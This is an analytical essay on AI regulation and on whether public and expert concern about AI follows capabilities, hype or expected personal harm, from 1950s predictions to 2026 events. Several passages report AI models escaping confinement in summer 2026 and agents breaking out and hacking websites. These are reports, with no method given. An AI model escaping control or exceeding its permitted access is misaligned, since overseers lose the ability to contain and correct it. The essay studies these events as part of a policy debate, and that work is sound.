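| EU powers over general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2026 |
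| EU duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act | Proposed, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft |
| Outside safety auditors for American frontier developers | White House deadline of 31 December 2026 |
| "Manchester Compact" | British proposal for 2027 |

### Concern, incidents and rivalry

Public concern cannot explain the timing of these steps. It jumped in the United States in 2023 and then stayed level, while the pauses and the toughest bills all came in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's first pause also came before the resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn. Each of OpenAI's pauses followed an escape by one of its models.

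Expert concern had an earlier and less visible effect. The "Critical" threshold that Astra crossed existed because people had worried about such a model in 2023, when no model was close to crossing it. Without the framework, OpenAI would still have had to respond to a break-in at another company, but Astra's test results would not have obliged it to do anything. Demands for audits, incident reports and safety cases also come from people who had studied the problem for years. Unlike the men at Villa Serbelloni, companies and legislators had proposals ready to use when the incidents happened.

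The warnings of September helped to attract attention in Congress, but work on legislation had already begun. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Jacob Coxon had resigned only two days before that report, so they must have begun drafting the bill before his resignation. By 15 September the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) attributes this rare cooperation to alarm about AI. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those 11 bills had reached the floor of the House.

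This is less than one would expect from polls in September, when large majorities of Americans wanted independent safety standards and a slowdown or halt in AI development. Few voters choose a candidate because of AI, so politicians risk little by ignoring these majorities.

Rivalry with China gives politicians a reason to ignore them. After his meeting with Xi, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead and intended to stay there. His administration has been stricter in practice. A White House body called the SI Force set the December deadline for companies to hire outside auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise how the administration already handles new models.

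Companies use the same argument about one another, because a company that stops alone loses customers to its competitors, much as a country fears losing its lead. In a policy statement that September, OpenAI supported international rules on when development should slow or stop, even if they delayed its own models, but it had released Astra the same month. The *Qiushi* essay weakens the claim that China would never agree to slow down, although Beijing has not offered to.

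## Does concern about AI rise and fall with enthusiasm for it?

Americans' concern about AI did not fall when confidence in the technology weakened in 2025, and it had not risen by autumn 2026, although AI was improving much faster. Fear of AI therefore does not simply rise and fall with enthusiasm for it. The harm people expect in their own lives better explains the public's concern. Specialists have more often become alarmed in response to what AI can do. Companies' talk of AI's immense power may have added to concern in both groups.

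### Three explanations

Concern may follow AI's capabilities, rising when machines start doing things that only people could do before. It may instead follow hype, meaning exaggerated claims about what AI will soon do. An executive who says AI will soon surpass people attracts investors but may also frighten the public. Or concern may follow the harm that people experience or expect in their own lives, such as losing a job or being cheated by a faked voice.

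During a boom, machines improve, companies promise more and use spreads all at once, so it is impossible to tell which of these explains a rise in concern. The jump in Americans' concern in 2023 fits all three explanations, although most of those who were worried had never used ChatGPT, so they were probably reacting to harm they expected.

An AI winter is a better test of whether concern follows capability or hype. Existing machines don't get worse when funding falls, so concern should stop growing if it follows capability and fall if it follows hype. The best test is a boom that falters, when confidence drops while the machines keep improving and more people use them, because only the hype explanation then predicts a clear fall in concern.

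| If concern follows | In a winter | In a boom | When a boom falters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | It levels off | It rises with each advance | It keeps rising if AI keeps improving |
| Hype | It falls with the promises | It rises with the promises | It falls soon after confidence does |
| Harm in people's own lives | It falls only if people stop using AI or losing work to it | It rises as use spreads | It holds steady or rises while use grows |

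The explanations overlap. For example, a worker whom AI has never harmed may expect it to harm her because a company has promised its investors a product that does her job.

### Promises and threats

The hype explanation has historical support. Garvey (2018) argues in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that threats can raise money for AI as well as promises can, because both are claims about what the technology will become.

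In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected that this was "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that it was their duty to alert the country's intellectual leaders. ARPA soon began to fund them and other AI pioneers generously.

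Such claims also frightened people. President Kennedy called unemployment caused by technology the main domestic challenge of the 1960s, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics listed more than 800 publications on automation and related changes from 1956 to 1963. Garvey writes that these fears were fading by the late 1960s, as it became clear that the pioneers could not keep their promises. This fits the hype explanation. But American unemployment also fell below 4 per cent in those years, and people who can easily find work have less reason to fear machines. The fears could equally well have faded because people expected less harm in their own lives.

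By the early 1980s, promises about AI were no longer persuasive, and Edward Feigenbaum began warning of a threat from Japan. In 1981 he gave a keynote speech in Tokyo praising Japan's Fifth Generation project and calling for more international cooperation. Back in the United States, he toured computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project. In a 1983 book, he and Pamela McCorduck wrote that Japan could become the world's dominant industrial power and leave America a "great postindustrial agrarian society". The Japanese project was basic research and included no plans for commercial products. Even so, the alarm helped to justify DARPA's billion-dollar Strategic Computing Initiative, and Europe responded with a $1.5 billion programme. Joseph Weizenbaum pointed out in a review that, 25 years earlier, American researchers had described much the same machines as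 nearly finished.

Garvey's history gives a reason to doubt that fear of AI fades along with hype. Feigenbaum raised the alarm because promises no longer worked, so a slump might produce more warnings. But he was warning that a rival would build AI first, and he wanted to build more of it, whereas those who warn of extinction mostly want AI companies to slow down.

Critics reply that such warnings still serve the companies. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) objects that technology "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. If the public believes both claims, it has reason to leave the companies in charge. Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who led the chapter on ethics and safety in a report by AAAI (2025), took the suspicion seriously but wondered whether a company benefits from people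 thinking its product will end humanity. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect that AI leaders had selfish reasons for backing calls to slow down, but still think dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

### The slump of 2025

The boom that began with ChatGPT has faltered once, in 2025, and only in the opinion of specialists and commentators. The AAAI report, published that March, was an early sign. According to The Decoder, 24 experienced researchers worked on the report, and 475 people, two thirds of them from universities, answered a survey for it. TechSpot reports that 76 per cent of respondents thought "scaling up" existing methods, by adding computing power and data, was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

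This result is consistent with researchers thinking AGI possible. Some may have expected it to come from new methods, and others may have called it unlikely while still giving it a 10 or 20 per cent chance. The respondents also wanted safeguards, and 82 per cent thought AGI should be publicly owned if private companies developed it, but 70 per cent opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms were in place.

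Rodney Brooks, who led the report's chapter on hype, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, described AI researchers as feeling drowned out. Of those who answered his questions, 79 per cent disagreed that public perception of AI's abilities matched reality, and 74 per cent thought hype was driving the direction of research. Only about 170 people, 36 per cent of the survey's respondents, answered this part, and those annoyed by hype were probably more likely to do so. Barfield likewise found, in *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI*, that many researchers regarded company leaders' predictions of AGI as marketing.

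The researchers who doubted the hype still worried about AI. When the survey asked about the most pressing ethical challenges, 75 per cent chose misinformation and 59 per cent chose privacy. These worries don't depend on AGI, so researchers who doubted AGI had no reason to drop them.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it was a smaller advance than many people had expected. Senator notes that researchers then became more sceptical that building larger models would lead to AGI. He also cites an estimate from an MIT project that 95 per cent of companies' trials of generative AI were failing, although 78 per cent of organisations used AI for at least one purpose. Such figures added to the debate about whether investors had created a bubble, in which prices rise far above what an industry can earn and then collapse.

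Observers disagreed about how far the supposed bubble had got. Brooks cites the consultancy Gartner, which judged in November 2024 that hype about generative AI had just passed its peak. Senator, writing after GPT-5's release, thought the hype was still approaching its peak.

Concern did not fall when confidence did. Pew's measure of American concern was almost the same in June 2025, two months before GPT-5's release, as a year later. Pew could have missed a dip of a few months between those dates, but another poll came sooner after the release. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) describes a question that asks people to choose between the statement that AI could greatly improve their lives and the statement that it threatens their quality of life through job loss, loss of privacy or abuse of data. In January 2026, 49 per cent chose the risks and 43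 per cent the benefits. In the first survey of the series, which one chart dates to 2020 and another to August 2023, the benefits had led by about 52 per cent to 33.

These results count against the simple version of the hype explanation, which some people had stated in advance. HIIG's *AI in the hype cycle* (2019), an essay from a Berlin internet research institute, suggested that a new winter might bring the debate "back down to earth" and discourage visions of hostile superintelligence. But in 2025 Americans' fear that AI would end humanity grew while their fear for jobs in their own industries eased, and one explanation can hardly account for both changes.

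But 2025 was a weak test because the hype had not stopped. O'Sullivan was still complaining about companies' prophecies that December. Investment also continued, and people who don't follow AI news may never have heard that GPT-5 was a disappointment. The year shows only that concern can survive a loss of confidence among people who follow AI closely.

### AI as a normal technology

The most influential sceptical account of superintelligence does not depend on AI falling short of expectations. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called AI "normal" to mean that it is a tool people can and should control, and that it will change society over decades. They did not mean that AI is unimportant, since they also counted electricity and the internet as normal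 technologies.

*AI as Normal Technology* describes four stages of technological change. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a more capable model speeds up only the first. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic program, for instance, still has to satisfy regulators, retrain staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrated the delay with an estimate that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

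Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged when GPT-5 disappointed people, but they thought many of the new readers had misunderstood it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) says that they expected slow effects even if AI kept improving rapidly, so neither one disappointing product nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against their view. They cited GPT-5 itself to show that people's use of AI lags behind its abilities. Almost a year after OpenAI had released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users tried them on a given day. O'Reilly adds that this figure was for free users, and that it was below 7 per cent even among paying customers.

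If they are right, people have little reason to fear a sudden takeover but may reasonably worry about the harms that came with earlier technologies, such as inequality. Public concern should then follow AI's slow spread through workplaces rather than the latest model.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals. The same group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself to superintelligence within a few years. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that a gradual start to AI's effects wouldn't prove that the later effects will resemble those of electricity.

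That reply also argues that two of the essay's concrete predictions are failing. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

### What 2026 changed

Results in 2026 contradicted some claims about AI's limits. In spring 2025, TechSpot reported that the performance of the best models had "plateaued". VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, and a run of other results within ten days. Simon and Newell's promise of an important new theorem was fulfilled nearly sixty years late.

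The AAAI respondents' doubt about AGI is harder to judge because people don't agree on what would count as AGI. They could still be right that larger models alone won't produce it. But anyone who took their answer to mean that progress was about to slow was wrong. Similarly, Newport (2026) wrote that September, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that superintelligence was "many, many key technical innovations away". He may be right, but his argument gives no reason to expect progress with existing methods to pause.

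Narayanan and Kapoor's account has held up better, with two exceptions. In 2025 they thought AI was nowhere close to improving itself and that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence anyway, though they conceded that achieving it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was telling machine learning researchers that AI's abilities in their field were advancing very rapidly. He defended the framework "unless and until" something like self-improvement broke the pattern, which leaves more room for an exception than the original essay did.

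The other exception concerns control. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without giving it the right goals did not seem "particularly hard". The escapes of summer 2026 showed that control was harder than the companies had assumed. However, OpenAI's later remedies, such as cutting training off from the internet, needed no scientific breakthrough, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected.

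Their main prediction, that AI would affect the economy slowly, still looked sound in spring 2026. In May, Thompson (2026) noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and the number of radiologists, long expected to lose their work to AI, was still rising. Growth reached an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, but Axios attributed this partly to spending on building AI, which can raise growth without AI making workers more productive.

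For specialists, the year's events favour the explanation that concern follows AI's capabilities. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls sceptical computer scientists saying they would panic about an AI takeover once AI agents broke out of confinement and hacked websites together, and once AI solved the most famous problems in mathematics. He thinks both have now happened, and complains that people keep replacing each sign with a harder one. His account is from memory, but it describes people who tied their concern to specific capabilities years before AI had them.

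Other specialists were unmoved. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" was a science-fiction term and that the name "artificial intelligence" was bound to cause hysteria. He blamed the autumn's alarm on naive young people at AI companies, many of whom, he said, were not really engineers. That description does not fit Jacob Coxon, who had trained models for three years, or Geoffrey Hinton. But Jordan's reaction shows that advances that alarm one expert may not alarm another. In the Expert Survey, too, respondents forecast shorter timelines in 2023 without giving higher estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe.

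The public's overall concern did not rise as AI became more capable. In Quinnipiac's polls, it barely changed between March and September 2026, despite heavy news coverage of AI's advances and escapes. The published polls end before the Riemann proof, but a theorem about prime numbers seems unlikely to worry people who were not worried by the escapes.

### Less excitement, more use

In earlier cycles, enthusiasm for AI fell because the machines failed. But since 2021, the share of Americans who are mainly excited about AI has halved in Pew's surveys, even though AI has become far more capable and chatbots have spread. If fear and excitement were two responses to the same hype, they should have risen together. During the revival after 2009, optimism about AI and fear of losing control of it were both common in the New York Times.

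Fading novelty is the simplest explanation, since people stop being excited about things they use every day, but it doesn't explain why familiarity hasn't also made AI less frightening. Roar News' *The Imminent Burst* describes a King's College London survey of 2,055 adults in Britain, which found that experience with AI did not make people comfortable with it and that almost half were limiting their use of it. The share who saw more risks than benefits rose by four percentage points between 2023 and 2026 and passed 50 per cent. If the earlier sample was of similar size, the rise is only slightly more than chance would produce.

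One respondent wrote that "although I use it every day I really wish it wasn't a thing". Seventy per cent thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest why this pressure is new. People took up the internet gradually in the 1990s, as computers became cheaper and websites multiplied. A new AI ability reaches everyone at once, so people must keep deciding whether to use it, while others warn them that they will fall behind. AI can therefore feel overwhelming even to someone who hardly uses it.

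The promise that a program will do employees' work is good news for their employer but bad news for them. Garvey's link between promises and threats may therefore hold even though excitement and fear no longer rise together. This would also help explain why young Americans, many of them looking for a first job, have become more worried about AI while using it more than older Americans do. Hype and expected harm are hard to separate here, because workers base their expectations partly on companies' predictions.

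### A crash or a stall

"AI winter" can mean a collapse in investment or a halt in technical progress, and one can happen without the other. In the late 1980s, investment collapsed partly because the technology had reached its limits. Expert systems could also deteriorate once their owners stopped paying specialists to maintain them. But a trained language model keeps its abilities when its maker's share price falls, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can keep running it.

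Senator distinguishes three ways in which a boom can end. Disillusionment brings a winter, as it did for expert systems. With realism, excitement fades slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. In what he calls an explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. He puts the internet in this last group, although investors lost a great deal of money on it after the hype of the late 1990s.

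A financial crash would probably slow the building of data centres and the training of larger models. People would have little reason to stop worrying about their jobs, because recessions destroy jobs and companies short of money have more reason to replace staff with software. Specialists who fear losing control of AI might feel they had gained time, but existing models would be as capable as before. Reporters could still write less about AI's dangers as they turned to banks and pensions, and it would be easy to mistake the drop in coverage for a drop in concern.

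A stall in AI progress would be more likely to change which risks people worry about than to end their concern. Researchers would push back their forecasts, and fear of losing control of AI would probably weaken first among those who follow the technology closely. Fraud, surveillance and misinformation would continue, because they don't require better models than today's. If adoption lags behind invention by years, effects on employment could keep growing after the models stopped improving.

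Concern could also cause an AI winter, although neither earlier winter began that way. Senator fears that companies racing one another may release systems they don't understand, and that a disaster killing many people or losing a great deal of money would bring sweeping regulation and cut off research funding.
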